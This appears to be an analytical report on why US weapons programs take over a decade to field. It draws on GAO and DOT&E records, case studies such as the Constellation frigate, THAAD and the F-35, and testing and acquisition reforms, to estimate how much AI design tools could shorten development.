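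Cost, data ownership and secrecy are also obstacles to digital twins. A twin needs a large early investment in computers, software and specialists, and a manufacturer may own data that the government needs for it. The program for the Long Range Standoff missile, a nuclear cruise missile, had trouble building a digital thread because its classified systems have no automatic connection to other networks. The Navy's program for a new communications aircraft could not get enough network access at the right classification level during planning. An American version of ChatBearing would face some of the same difficulties, but it might spread faster than digital twins have because an engineer can use a tool for one calculation without reorganizing the whole program's data.

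The Army's next assault aircraft better shows what happens when a program adopts these methods. The Army calls it a "pathfinder" for digital engineering, and the program has begun a digital twin and a digital thread. It received two virtual prototypes in July 2025 but doesn't expect a first flight until early 2028, about two and a half years later. In between, the contractor has to build a real aircraft and run pre-flight tests.

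The Army wants to start low-rate production 18 months early, although an earlier risk analysis warned that it could start as much as 18 months late. The Army has also moved up delivery of the physical prototype by at least three months. Officials told GAO that the earlier date left them less opportunity to reduce the aircraft's weight before delivery, and the growing weight already threatens some of its planned missions.

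### From a part to a program, and from a trial to a publication

Most demonstrations time a single component or phase, so Amdahl's law applies twice, first within design and then across the whole program. Suppose calculations like ChatBearing's take up 30 percent of design time, and the rest goes into fitting parts together, settling disagreements and reviewing the result. Making the calculations 60 times faster would then make design 1.42 times faster. In the hypothetical 144-month program, with 36 months of design, that would save less than 11 months and make the whole program 1.08 times faster.

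Published speedups are probably larger than typical ones. A research team that finds its tool saves no time has little to publish, and a company has no reason to announce such a result. Developers also tend to choose their own test problems and baselines. An engineer who has to enter the data, check the answer and get it approved may save much less time than the difference between three minutes and several hours.

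Secrecy could bias the public record in the other direction. A weapons laboratory with a very effective design tool has good reason not to disclose it, and outsiders can't see what runs on the closed networks that exclude commercial models. The T-7A's early speed was public within a few years, but its delays took much longer to accumulate. There could be a similar wait before anyone can compare the promised speed of an AI tool adopted in 2026 with the time it took to field a weapon designed with it.

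## Program records: how long US weapons take and why they run late

The T-7A is only one program, and its delays might be unusual. GAO's July 2026 assessment covers 104 of the Pentagon's costliest programs: 75 major defense acquisition programs, 23 programs that use the middle tier, and six future programs that have yet to enter a formal procedure. The cycle times below are for the 75 major programs.

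### What GAO's averages include

Forty-three of the 75 programs have reached IOC, after an average of 132 months, or 11 years. Program offices expect another 17 to take an average of 149 months. The other 15 have either no IOC date or a classified one, so neither average includes them. The headline figure of just over 12 years matches the forecast average for the 17 programs that have not reached IOC. The average for all 60 programs with actual or expected dates is about 137 months.

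GAO expects the average to rise. In its 2025 assessment, GAO found that 24 of the 30 major programs that had not reached IOC had postponed it since their first full estimate. In 2026 only two programs officially postponed IOC by more than a year, down from six, but eight others delayed the tests or production decisions that come before IOC, mostly without changing the IOC date to match. The Navy, for instance, still plans IOC for its Columbia-class ballistic missile submarine in October 2030, although it expects the first boat at least 18 months after the contracted delivery date. Six more programs are working out new IOC dates, mostly after long delays. The average excludes them for now and will probably rise when they are added back.

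The average excludes canceled programs such as the M-10 Booker, an armored vehicle that the Army spent more than seven years developing.

### Whether programs have become slower

The typical program does not seem to take longer than it did decades ago. In *Acquisition Cycle Time*, Tate (2016) studied about 100 programs and parts of programs for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research center that works for the Pentagon. Tate found that the median cycle time had been about eight years since the late 1980s, with no upward trend for aircraft, ships, ground systems or space systems. In *Cycle-times and Cycles of Acquisition Reform*, Dwyer, Tidwell and colleagues (2020) studied 237 completed and 39 active programs going back to 1962 and also found no significant trend. In their data, fixed-wing aircraft averaged 6.3 years, ships and submarines 6.8, and helicopters 7.7.

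Two older studies are harder to reconcile. RAND's *An Analysis of Weapon System Acquisition Intervals, Past and Present* covered 30 years of aircraft, missiles and helicopters, and found that the time from the start of full-scale development to the first operational delivery had changed only slightly. A decade later, *An Analysis of Weapon System Acquisition Schedules* (Drezner and Smith, 1990) concluded that the time to design and develop a weapon had apparently grown, though it varied widely within each decade. Both could be right if the growth came before full-scale development. The later studies would mostly miss such growth because they usually start measuring at Milestone B.

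The impression that everything takes longer comes partly from the most expensive programs, where Tate found an upward trend in duration and a growing number of extreme outliers. The V-22, an aircraft with tilting rotors, took about 21 years. Outliers also help explain why GAO's average is so far above Tate's eight years, since they raise a mean much more than a median. GAO also looks only at programs that are current at the time, which probably include a larger share of slow ones because those stay active for longer.

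Cancellations make the long-run record look better than it was. Tate cites an Army review which found that only about a quarter of the service's development and test spending between 1995 and 2009 went to programs that fielded anything. The Marine Corps had been trying to buy a fast, long-range amphibious troop carrier since 1995, and in 2016 it did not expect to field one before 2025. The official count started over with each new program, but the Marines' wait was at least 30 years from the stated need.

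Tate finds it surprising that cycle times have stayed level, because weapons have become far more complex. One explanation he offers is that design and manufacturing methods improved about as fast as complexity grew. If so, armed forces used earlier gains in design productivity to get more ambitious weapons rather than to get weapons sooner. They could do the same with AI. An army whose engineers can design a missile in half the time may ask for a more complicated one, and get a better weapon in about the same time as before.

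### How the time divides into phases

Applying Amdahl's formula to these programs requires knowing how much of their time design takes, which the standard records don't show. Van Atta, Kneece and colleagues (2015) checked a number of the Pentagon's regular reports to Congress for another IDA study, *Assessing Weapon System Acquisition Cycle Times*, and found no entries for decisions before Milestone B.

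They therefore studied six programs through documents and interviews. Most were meant to meet needs the services first stated between 2004 and 2010, and most were expected to reach initial operational capability (IOC) in 2020 or later. That is roughly a decade or more from stated need to first use, for programs that were mainly electronics and missile defenses and included no new ship or aircraft.

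The Army review that Tate cites gives ranges for the time from the decision to look for new equipment to production approval at Milestone C. It advised the Army to expect 6 to 11 years for a new system that uses only proven technology, and 8 to 14 years for a revolutionary one. This period overlaps with the eight years from Milestone B to IOC, so the two can't be added together. Both include building and testing prototypes as well as design, so neither shows how much of the time goes to design. That share surely differs a great deal between a truck and a stealth aircraft.

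### The recorded causes of delay

Van Atta and colleagues counted 30 programs started since 2000 whose IOC had slipped by more than two years, and the average slip among them was 52 months. Programs usually run late for several reasons at once. The table lists the main ones, with examples from GAO's annual assessment, its June 2026 report, and Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines*, which summarizes the assessment. The jammer example comes from Van Atta and colleagues.

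| Cause | Example | What faster or better design could do |
|---|---|---|
| Immature technology | A new short-range air defense interceptor has no fully mature critical technologies | Little until the hardware works |
| Unstable design | Constellation-class frigate | A great deal |
| Software | The Space Force ended a GPS control system after more than 13 years of development | Possibly a great deal, if AI also speeds up coding and debugging |
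| Faults and poor test results | A Navy landing craft needs new power equipment before it can finish operational testing | Prevent some faults and shorten repairs |
| Demanding or changed requirements | After years of delay, the Navy accepted a less capable landing ship with an existing design | Show early what a requirement would cost in time |
| Funding and contracts | The Next Generation Jammer lost time to funding problems and a protest over the contract award | Almost nothing |
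| Supply and production | The Orca undersea drone ran about five years late over materials and pressure vessels | Help only if designers choose parts that are easier to make |
| Waiting for scarce facilities | A missile-warning satellite completed in January 2026 could not launch before October because the launch schedule was full | Nothing |

Counts of these causes are rough. Van Atta and colleagues cite a Pentagon analysis of 115 delayed programs, in which testing revealed at least one performance problem in 87. They suspect that many of these problems began with technology that could not do what the program needed in the time available, though they call this unconfirmed. The analysis counts programs, so it doesn't show how many months each cause added. Whether the tests themselves added time is a separate question.

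Paperwork may delay programs less than its reputation suggests. In the six programs that Van Atta and colleagues studied, contract protests and rewritten plans generally caused delays of months rather than years. However, Dwyer and colleagues cite a GAO study of 24 programs in which staff took an average of two years to complete the steps for one milestone review. The two findings are compatible if engineers can keep working while the program office prepares its documents.

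Delays caused by immature technology are hard for AI design tools to fix. The Navy's new destroyer radar, whose finished copies now sit in storage, needed gallium nitride chips to get enough power and sensitivity into a limited space. Each radar uses several thousand modules with these chips. The technology was not ready when the program began, and separate Pentagon programs had to mature it first. Designing the rest of the radar in a week would not have made the chips available. AI might help with the chips, but someone would still have to make and test them.

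Tate used a standard model to estimate how long large, fairly difficult software projects should take, then compared the estimates with recent weapon programs that relied heavily on software. The estimates looked like a lower limit on the programs' actual cycle times. Tate concluded that software had become, or was becoming, the part of a program that determines its schedule. If that is right, AI that writes and checks code could shorten a program by more than AI that designs airframes. How much time it saved would depend on how long programmers spend coordinating and discovering unforeseen work, which Tate treats as basic limits on the speed of software projects.

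Some programs run late partly because their original schedules were too short. Tate compared each program's first schedule with the average for its type, so a program planned for six years when similar ones take eight counts as 25 percent too optimistic. Programs with more optimistic schedules slipped more, and on average they slipped by a larger percentage than the optimism alone would explain. Tate also describes research on space probes in which nearly all the failures occurred when NASA tried to develop a probe faster than its complexity seemed to allow. AI could increase delays measured against the official schedule even while it speeds up the work. If officials cut two years from a plan because they expect faster design, and the tools save only one, the weapon will arrive a year earlier than it would have without them but still count as a year late.

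### The Constellation frigate

The Constellation-class frigate best supports the view that design can be the slow step. The Navy began the program in 2017, after disappointment with its Littoral Combat Ship, and tried to reduce risk by modifying an existing Italian frigate design and using many technologies proven on other ships. In April 2020, it hired Fincantieri Marinette Marine to design and build the first ship. It planned to buy up to 20 ships for more than $22 billion.

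The modifications grew until the result was closer to a new ship. A spokesperson quoted by Naval Technology listed a hull more than 23 feet longer, a redesigned topside, different hull plating, a new machinery control system and changes to the systems that run through the ship. Such changes affect one another, because a heavier system in one compartment can force engineers to move equipment in several others. Captain Andy Gold, the program manager, attributed some of the delay to a poor understanding of how complex the adaptation would be, according to Defense Daily's *Frigate Manager Says Design To Finish This Year*.

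Construction began in August 2022 anyway. The Secretary of the Navy approved it using progress measures that overstated the design's stability, though even by those measures the design was incomplete. Shipyards build a frigate in large modules, each of which requires reliable detailed drawings. Breaking Defense (2024) quotes GAO's finding that, more than 18 months after construction began, the unstable design had undermined confidence in those drawings and work had effectively stalled. GAO's *Navy Frigate* (2024) reported that the Navy expected the first ship to be three years late.

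By July 2025, the builder also reported that the ship's weight had grown by more than 1,100 metric tons over the first estimates. GAO reports that the Navy and the yard considered ways of saving weight, such as leaving primer off steel plates and reducing the capacity of the firefighting system. Navy officials said they had validated the design's maturity in May 2025, but the functional design was still incomplete in September. That November, the Navy cut the class to two ships and stopped work on four of the six under contract. By March 2026, it was considering whether to end the last two as well.

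A labor shortage also contributed to the delay. An unreleased Navy chart attributed much of the delay to the yard's trouble hiring and keeping experienced workers, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). If design had caused the whole three-year delay, finishing the design by August 2022 would have meant delivery of the first ship in April 2026, the contracted date, instead of 2029. The program would then have taken about nine years from its start instead of twelve, a 1.33-fold speedup. Because of the labor shortage, the actual speedup would be smaller, perhaps much smaller.

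AI tools would have had to do more than produce drawings quickly. With a model that recalculated the ship's weight after every change, the Navy might have seen the weight problem before it signed the contract. Faster design would also have reduced the temptation to start building before the drawings were finished, because they would have been months away instead of years. But the Navy would still have had to decide to wait for them and to stop asking for changes, and it might have asked for more if a tool had made changes easier.

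The Navy is avoiding most of the design work on its next frigate, the FF(X). It plans to use the hull of an existing Coast Guard cutter, largely unmodified, and has matched the ship's requirements to a simpler mission. This may well be quicker than using any design tool, but the ship will do less. Trevithick (2026) reported in September, in *Shipbuilder Behind Failed Constellation Class Wants Back Into The U.S. Navy Frigate*, that the builder of the failed Constellation class wants to return to the frigate program, though it is unclear whether the Navy will be interested.

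### Whether other countries are faster

If long schedules came mainly from American rules, other countries should have much shorter ones. Dwyer and colleagues tried to check this for China, using press reports, reference websites and a US naval intelligence report.

| Chinese system | Approximate years to field | US average for the type |
|---|---|---|
| J-20 stealth fighter | 16 | 6.3 |
| Y-20 transport aircraft | 11 | 6.3 |
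| Type 093 submarine | 9 | 6.8 |
| Type 052 destroyer | 9 | 6.8 |
| Shandong aircraft carrier | 6 | 6.8 |

By these figures, China was slower in four of the five cases, but the comparison is weak. It compares individual Chinese systems, some among the country's most ambitious, with US averages that include much simpler programs. The slowest US programs took longer than any of the five Chinese systems. The start dates may not be comparable either, because outsiders have to infer when a Chinese program began. The end dates are also uncertain, since the J-20 reportedly had engine problems when it entered service.

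The data also stop in 2020. They cover no third country, so they can't show whether European or Russian programs are faster. They do give some reason to doubt that American procedure explains most of the delay. Dwyer and colleagues think the technology in a weapon probably affects its schedule more than how officials oversee it. If they are right, China's engineers face many of the same slow steps, which would also limit how much China gains from a lead in design tools.

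## Test records: whether testing causes delay or reveals its causes

Testing can delay a weapon by revealing a fault that engineers then have to fix. A trial may also start late because no target or ship is available, and even a trial that goes to plan takes time. Better design tools might prevent some of the faults, but they can't make targets or ships available.

### What each kind of test establishes

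Weapons go through developmental tests of the design, operational tests by typical users, and *live-fire tests*. In live-fire tests, testers attack a combat-ready system to see what damage it survives, or fire a weapon at realistic targets to see what damage it does. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), contractors and the government share developmental testing, but the government runs operational and live-fire tests itself.

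Operational tests often find problems that developmental tests should have caught. DOT&E explains that operational tests are often the first to combine real users with realistic missions and threats. For example, developmental tests of Spider, a networked anti-personnel munition, focused on technical requirements. Soldiers then found they could not operate or maintain it, partly because the control software was so complicated. DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2018) reports a resulting delay of seven years to full-rate production.

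Certification adds an official judgment that a system is safe enough to use, separate from how well it fights. Airworthiness officials decide the conditions in which crews may fly an aircraft. Explosive safety reviewers want evidence that a munition won't go off in storage or transport, so testers drop samples, heat them and shoot at them. Cybersecurity officials have to authorize a system before it connects to a government network. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that one such authorization can take 12 to 18 months. They cite a mid-2026 survey of Pentagon decision-makers in which nobody reported a time under six months.

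Some tests need a minimum number of shots or hours however good the design is. To show with 90 percent confidence that a missile works at least 90 percent of the time, testers need 22 successful shots in a row, or 38 shots in total if one fails. A factory has to build those missiles first. An engine endurance test takes as many hours as the engine has to run, although testers can save time by running several engines at once. Other tests depend on the weather. Testers tried the F-35 fighter in extreme cold in January and February 2018, and a jet that was ready in March would probably have had to wait for the next winter.

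### What the test office found about delays

The count of 115 delayed programs mentioned earlier comes from DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014). The office oversaw 320 programs at the time and selected those that had slipped by at least six months and had a full-rate production decision after 2000, except for a few classified ones.

Problems with conducting the tests, such as unavailable targets or faulty instruments, contributed to delays in 26 of the 115 programs. All 26 delays also had at least one other cause. Tests found faults in 87 programs, 38 of them only in developmental testing, 17 only in operational testing and 32 in both. Funding, scheduling or management problems affected 72 programs, and 61 had trouble with manufacturing, software or integration.

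An earlier Pentagon review of 40 badly delayed programs had similar results. Faults found in testing had delayed 37 of them, according to *DoD testers not to blame for delays* (2011). ExecutiveGov reported that testing itself had delayed seven but was never the main cause.

DOT&E stood to benefit from these findings. Inside Defense reported that the 2014 analysis could help the office's supporters in an expected fight in Congress over its independence. But Ashton Carter, then the Pentagon's top weapons buyer, co-signed the memo on the earlier review, and a weapons buyer has little reason to protect testers. GAO, which is independent of the Pentagon, also found in *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) that DOT&E's oversight had led to few significant disputes and limited increases in cost and schedule.

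A more serious limitation is that these studies count only delays. If a program plans two years of testing and finishes on time, testing has caused no delay, but the weapon may still have arrived two years later than it would have without the tests. Spending gives a rough idea of how much time testing takes. A RAND report cited in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) found that testing accounts for 21 percent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15 percent for guided weapons. If testing took up the same share of development time, removing all of it would make aircraft development only 1.27 times faster, and the faults that tests reveal would remain.

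A late full-rate production decision doesn't always delay weapons deliveries. The decision for the Reaper drone slipped by more than seven years without affecting deliveries. After the Patriot PAC-3 air defense system missed some of its key requirements in a 2002 test, the Army kept buying missiles in two-year batches without a full-rate decision.

Design tools could prevent some, but not all, of the faults that tests find. In tests in 2009 and 2010, a guidance fuze for artillery shells was 63 percent reliable, when the Army had planned on 87 percent. Engineers had to change the design. Later, the Army moved production to a new plant, and the fuzes made there also had serious reliability problems. Better design tools might have prevented the first problem but probably not the second, since fuzes from the old production line later passed their operational test.

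### Switchblade and THAAD

Steckler says the Switchblade, a small American drone that explodes on its target, performed poorly in Ukraine because limits in its initial testing left it unprepared for Russian jamming. The Pentagon kept buying it, and Switchblades, at about $100,000 each, made up most of the drones that the Replicator program had delivered by its August 2025 deadline.

Longer trials in the United States might not have exposed the weakness. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* calls for more jammers and other transmitters, and a wider variety of them, so that American ranges can reproduce the crowded signals of a modern war. Long experience with a system does not guarantee that its weaknesses will be found either. Kane and Chaudhry point out that Patriot had been tested for decades by 2003, when its batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq and killed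 three aircrew. They blame a largely automatic mode that had led operators to trust whatever the system reported.

Testing did delay Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD), a US system that intercepts ballistic missiles, after its design was largely sound. The early missile was unsound and failed six intercept tests in a row, each for a different reason, including a contaminated battery and a connector that did not disconnect. Flight tests stopped for five years while engineers redesigned it.

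The redesigned missile began flight tests in fiscal 2006 and mostly succeeded. But the Missile Defense Agency could not develop target missiles fast enough, and two target failures prevented flight tests in 2008 and 2009. The agency dropped three tests and rewrote the schedule. According to DOT&E, the first two batteries were released to the Army in fiscal 2012. That was ten years later than originally planned and two years later than the 2006 plan. The target problems therefore explain at most about two of the ten years, and probably less, because ground tests were still finding faults in the missile and the radar.

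### How far simulation can replace trials

A good simulation can reduce the number of physical trials. The Army's test command has built digital models of its vehicle ranges, and its officials told GAO they can run far more trials on a computer than on the ground, including in weather the range doesn't have that day.

But a model needs data from physical tests. Engineers measure quantities such as drag, thrust and radar reflection and put them into the model. They then compare its predictions with the results of other tests, a step called validation. A close match gives them confidence in the model near the conditions they tested, but much less far from them. They can reuse much of the old data for a missile that closely resembles its predecessor, but not for an unusual shape generated with AI. The designs AI contributes most to may therefore also need the most physical testing.

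The Joint Simulation Environment, in which F-35 pilots fly against simulated enemies, took years to validate. The Pentagon originally scheduled it for 2017, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Military Training Nears Leap In Simulation Capability*. Officials accredited it, with limitations, on September 1, 2023, when it still had 65 known deficiencies. Pilots then flew all 64 required trials within the month, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*. They faced modern threats that no open-air range could provide, so the simulation added to physical trials as well as replacing some.

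The Pentagon once expected to approve full-rate production of the F-35 in 2019. Defense One reports that it did so in March 2024, after the COVID-19 pandemic and technical problems with the simulator delayed the simulated combat trials. By the time pilots finished them, Lockheed Martin had built over 900 of the jets, according to Breaking Defense's *F-35 program completes key combat simulations, could pave way for full-rate production* (2023). The late simulator therefore did little to keep jets out of service, but if the trials had revealed a serious design fault, hundreds of aircraft would already have had it.

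Engineers also have to update the simulation whenever the aircraft changes. A new version of the F-35's software first flew in developmental testing in December 2021. Work to add the matching aircraft model to the simulator began in August 2024, and DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* gives early fiscal 2027 as the target for accreditation, about five years after the first flight. The software was also very late.

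Enemy weapons are even harder to model because American engineers usually can't test them. DOT&E finds that rivals develop weapons faster than the Pentagon develops validated models of them. Recent Navy programs for shipboard electronic warfare, for example, had only two threat models validated by intelligence agencies. AI could help write such models, but it could not supply missing measurements of a foreign missile.

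### The cuts and waivers of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff and stop work the law did not require. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows authorized civilian positions falling from 89 to 30 within a month, then rising to 45 by January 2026. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives a starting figure of 126. The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, though some left the list because they had finished testing or been canceled. A halt to contractor support also disrupted access to test data for about two months, according to GAO (2026).

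Hegseth expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. In a speech that November about wider acquisition reforms, he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." On this view, buying a flawed weapon is less dangerous than fighting without a new one. By February 2026, DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of about 110 middle-tier programs, and its staff told GAO that the armed services might use the middle-tier route to avoid tests required by law. GAO warned that flawed weapons might reach troops but identified no case in which one had.

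The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 went further by creating a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive non-statutory requirements in testing, contracting and hiring. The board can't waive the legal requirement that DOT&E approve operational test plans for major defense acquisition programs. It probably matters more for software and smaller programs, where the Pentagon itself sets more of the rules. The strategy also requires the department to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release.

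GAO had called for a different kind of change in December 2025. It described testing as an early warning of unrealistic plans, but found that test policies for the two procedures that account for most weapons spending largely left out practices that leading companies use, such as involving testers early and testing in repeated rounds. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. Air Force test officials told GAO that, historically, programs usually had to wait for the signed final report to get test findings. That delay looks easy to remove. Sharing results immediately would let engineers start repairs sooner without cutting any tests.

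Critics of the cuts also want faster testing. In *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt and Guertin (2025) support automation and continuous testing. They were the last two people to run DOT&E before the cuts, so they have a stake in its reputation. They argue that few projects have used model-based methods for true operational testing in changing battle conditions, and that the Pentagon is dismissing people before it has tools to replace them.

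They also think less testing can slow adoption, because commanders hesitate to rely on a weapon whose limits they don't know. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Steckler describes a warship captain who delayed installing an AI software update in 2024, during fighting with Yemen's Houthi forces, because of uncertainty about using it in combat. But Steckler attributes this to missing doctrine and training, and doesn't say how well the Navy had tested the update.

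There is firmer evidence that losing testers can delay tests. The F-35 program held only three of the nine cybersecurity tests it had planned for fiscal 2025, mainly because the military team that conducts them had lost so many people.

Kane and Chaudhry would speed up security approvals for AI models but keep a separate, independent check of whether a model does what its maker claims. In a 2024 evaluation, the targeting system Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, a gap that a security review would not have revealed.

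Steckler wants testing to be "modernized, not eliminated," and to depend on the weapon. A new fighter may need years of trials, while troops can try a cheap drone in the field and discard it if it fails. Ukraine used to take one to two years to test and approve uncrewed systems, and now takes as little as two weeks. Such quick testing is much harder to justify for a missile that costs millions of dollars or a piloted jet.

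### What more designs would do to test ranges

In the queue model, a large increase in AI-made designs would lengthen waits sharply if test ranges are already near capacity. It is not publicly known how close American ranges are to capacity. DOT&E's report on test resources lists many shortages but gives no figure for spare capacity.

Some test facilities already have little spare capacity. Problems with conducting tests affected 16 of the 43 Navy programs in the 2014 study, often because ships or targets were unavailable. All the Missile Defense Agency's flight tests depend on two aging ships that collect data on missile flights in the Pacific, and their replacements are not expected to be fully ready until fiscal 2030 and 2031. The newest weapons also fly farther than the airspace over the ranges allows. The Navy needs a mobile target that can accurately imitate a diesel-electric submarine.

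Ten new long-range missiles might all need the same ships, targets and airspace for testing. Small drones would be easier to test because their makers can fly many of them over a field, although realistic jamming requires special equipment and permission to use the frequencies.

Staffing could become the bottleneck in testing before range capacity does. After the cuts, DOT&E's remaining staff told GAO that they were responsible for more programs, often outside their fields. Hiring could ease that shortage sooner than a new ship could reduce crowding at a missile range, though Kane and Chaudhry note that a security clearance alone takes most of a year.

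## Reforms as trials: what happened when the US removed procedural steps

American officials have often tried to speed up weapon programs by abolishing reviews and paperwork. Each attempt is a rough experiment, because if procedure determines how fast programs move, those exempted from it should reach the field sooner.

These reforms are rough experiments because officials chose which programs got easier rules, and nobody knows how the same programs would have fared under the usual rules. The effect may also be hard to detect. Abolishing the contracting stage in the hypothetical 144-month program would save 24 months, a 1.2-fold speedup. Real programs differ from one another by far more than that, so a reform could work as intended and still not show up clearly in the averages.

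The US has made many such attempts. In *Move Fast and Scale*, Hicks and Sherman quote Jacques Gansler, a former head of Pentagon acquisition, who in 2015 called the system a product of decades of reform initiatives, laws and commissions. In 2019, one panel made 93 more recommendations. In January 2021, the Pentagon was still adjusting to a reorganization that had split its top acquisition office in two and moved much of the oversight to the armed services. Dwyer and colleagues found no significant trend in cycle times since 1962, so the reforms have not visibly shortened them. The reforms may have kept cycle times from growing as weapons became more complex.

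### Urgent buying for Iraq

The usual example of success is the mine-resistant, ambush-protected vehicle (MRAP), an armored truck that the Pentagon rushed to Iraq to protect troops from roadside bombs. Secretary of Defense Robert Gates personally pushed the purchase through, and the military deployed tens of thousands. According to Hicks and Sherman, casualties among troops riding in them were about 75 percent lower than in Humvees, the lighter vehicles they had used before. That figure shows how badly troops needed the trucks, but it doesn't measure how much time the special procedure saved.

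GAO judged the approach successful in 2009. It reported that the program used only proven technologies and commercially available products, kept its requirements to a minimum, and produced, tested and fielded the vehicles at the same time. The program also had almost unlimited money. The Marine Corps' former program manager thought most programs could never have such favorable circumstances.

Because so many things changed at once, it is impossible to say how much of the speed came from dropping procedure. The case shows that the United States can field a great deal of equipment quickly when the design work is mostly finished. An AI design tool would have saved little time, because little design work remained.

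A peacetime effort from 2022 comes closer to testing procedure alone. Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, set up a team called the Competitive Advantage Pathfinder to clear structural and procedural obstacles for promising programs that were missing their cost or schedule targets. Hicks and Sherman report that the team brought fielding forward by an average of two to four years. The gain is large but believable, given the earlier GAO finding that staff took an average of two years to complete the steps for a single milestone review.

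Hicks was judging her own initiative, however, and the team picked programs that were already in trouble, which probably had more avoidable delay than most. The programs also had the backing of Hicks, the Pentagon's second-highest civilian, who could not have intervened for every program.

### Flexible contracts

An "other transaction agreement" is a contract that doesn't follow the standard federal terms, so Pentagon contracting officials can write terms to suit the project, usually a prototype. Supporters hoped these agreements would attract companies unwilling to deal with the normal rules. Breaking Defense (2019) reported early GAO figures showing that spending on prototypes through these agreements had nearly tripled to $3.7 billion, and that companies that did not typically work for the Pentagon played a significant part in 88 percent of the transactions.

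The 88 percent is less impressive than it looks, because including such a company is one of the main ways a project can qualify under the law. The figure also measures only who got the work, and new suppliers don't necessarily work quickly.

The evidence on the speed of other transaction agreements is poor, even after years of use. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) examined 18 weapon systems and found that the agreements had both advantages and risks, including weaker oversight of what contractors charge. Many programs therefore switch to a standard contract for production. The Pentagon had no systematic way to track which of those production contracts grew out of a prototype agreement, so it could not compare the speed of these weapons with that of similar weapons bought in the usual way. It has agreed to start tracking them.

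The switch also limits how much time a program can save. A program that avoids the standard terms for its prototype may have to negotiate them a few years later, when it wants to open a production line. Some of the delay is then only postponed, unless officials negotiate the production contract while engineers are still testing the prototype.

### The middle tier

The middle tier of acquisition is the largest of these experiments, and GAO has followed its most expensive programs for years. By law, a program on this path doesn't count as a major defense acquisition program, however much it costs. The path has one branch for rapid prototyping and another for rapid fielding, each with its own five-year limit. In 2026, the path's 23 most expensive programs had planned costs of at least $49 billion.

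Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programs that GAO examined entered the middle-tier path with immature technologies, some only at technology readiness level 3 or 4. Eight of the 18 appear to still be on the path, and seven of those have yet to mature their technologies. GAO had reported in 2025 on seven former middle-tier programs that also started with immature technology, and none was ready for production or fielding when it left the path.

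The count of 18 may be too low, because 11 programs started without identifying any critical technologies. One was the XM30, an infantry fighting vehicle. The Army put it on the path in 2018 but did not name its critical technologies until seven years later, when several turned out to be immature. The XM30's five years officially began only in 2021, when the program first committed money, so a program can stay within its limit while soldiers wait much longer.

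The F-15EX fighter had a better record. Its critical technologies were at level 7 or higher when it entered the rapid fielding branch, and it reached full-rate production within five years. Only one of the four programs that entered through that branch has fully moved into production, presumably this one. But the F-15EX is a new version of a fighter that has been flying since the 1970s, so it would probably have done well under any rules. Mature technology also did not prevent production problems. Losey (2023), in *‘We missed our mark’*, reported that Boeing expected to deliver the next jet nearly a year later than first planned.

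The program to replace the B-52 bomber's engines will take far longer. It started in the middle tier, moved to the standard path, then postponed the start of full development. The Air Force now expects the first usable capability in another seven years, for a total of 14. The new engines are a commercial type, so much of the work is probably fitting them to a bomber built in the early 1960s. GAO lists this among the programs that could still benefit from digital engineering, which might speed up the design and prevent expensive changes later. Better design tools may well help the program more than the easier procedure did.

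GAO sees "growing evidence" that middle-tier programs are not delivering usable weapons faster, but it does not compare them with how long the same programs would have taken on the standard path. If the armed services choose the middle tier for their most difficult projects, a hypersonic missile that takes eight years there might have taken ten on the standard path. GAO's sample also covers only the most expensive programs, a minority of the roughly 110 in the middle tier, and the simpler ones may do better.

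Comparing programs within the middle tier is more informative. They all followed much the same light procedure, and their results differed largely according to how ready their technology was. This counts against the strong form of the bottleneck view, because even after the Pentagon removed many of the formal steps, research and development was the slow part where the technology was not ready. Most of these weapons had not reached production, so factories could not yet have delayed them.

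AI design tools would not necessarily have rescued them. To raise a technology from level 4 to level 7, engineers have to build it, try it in realistic conditions, find out why it failed and design it again. AI could greatly shorten the redesign but would shorten the building and trials less. Suppose a program spends five years on this process, two of them on redesign. Making redesign ten times faster would cut the total from 60 months to about 38. If redesign took only six months of the five years, the same improvement would save about five months. GAO's data don't show which case is more typical.

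In July 2026, GAO recommended that programs on fast paths either start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately. The Pentagon agreed but has not yet acted on the recommendation. The change would almost certainly make the middle tier look faster, because years of early research would no longer count toward the five-year limit. Troops would get weapons sooner only if programs also fielded the parts that were ready without waiting for the rest. Leading companies do this by releasing a basic version first and improving it later, but 14 of the 23 middle-tier programs have no plans to do so.

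### Replicator

In August 2023, Hicks announced Replicator to address a different problem, the failure of promising prototypes to reach large-scale production. The Pentagon would choose uncrewed systems cheap enough to lose in combat, then use existing legal powers and constant pressure from senior leaders to buy them in quantity. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024) described the goal as fielding "multiple thousands" by August 2025.

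Current and former officials told DefenseScoop (2025) that the military had received hundreds of drones by the deadline. The Congressional Research Service also put the number in the hundreds, according to a Responsible Statecraft article that contrasted this figure with officials' claims of success. The exact number is classified (The Washington Times, 2025). T.S. Allen, a former director of the project, nevertheless declared "mission accomplished" and said the goal had been within reach when he left a few months earlier (Maher, 2025, *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*).

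Slow design can explain only part of the shortfall, because most of what Replicator delivered was the Switchblade, a drone already in production. Two other obstacles stand out in Hicks and Sherman's account, the budget and the industrial base. Planning and voting funds normally takes two years, and since 2011 the Pentagon had spent a total of nearly five years under stopgap funding, which largely freezes spending at its previous level. A Chinese company, DJI, dominated the market for small drones and many of their parts, and American makers had little capacity of their own. Replicator's leaders could not create suppliers of parts such as motors by putting pressure on officials.

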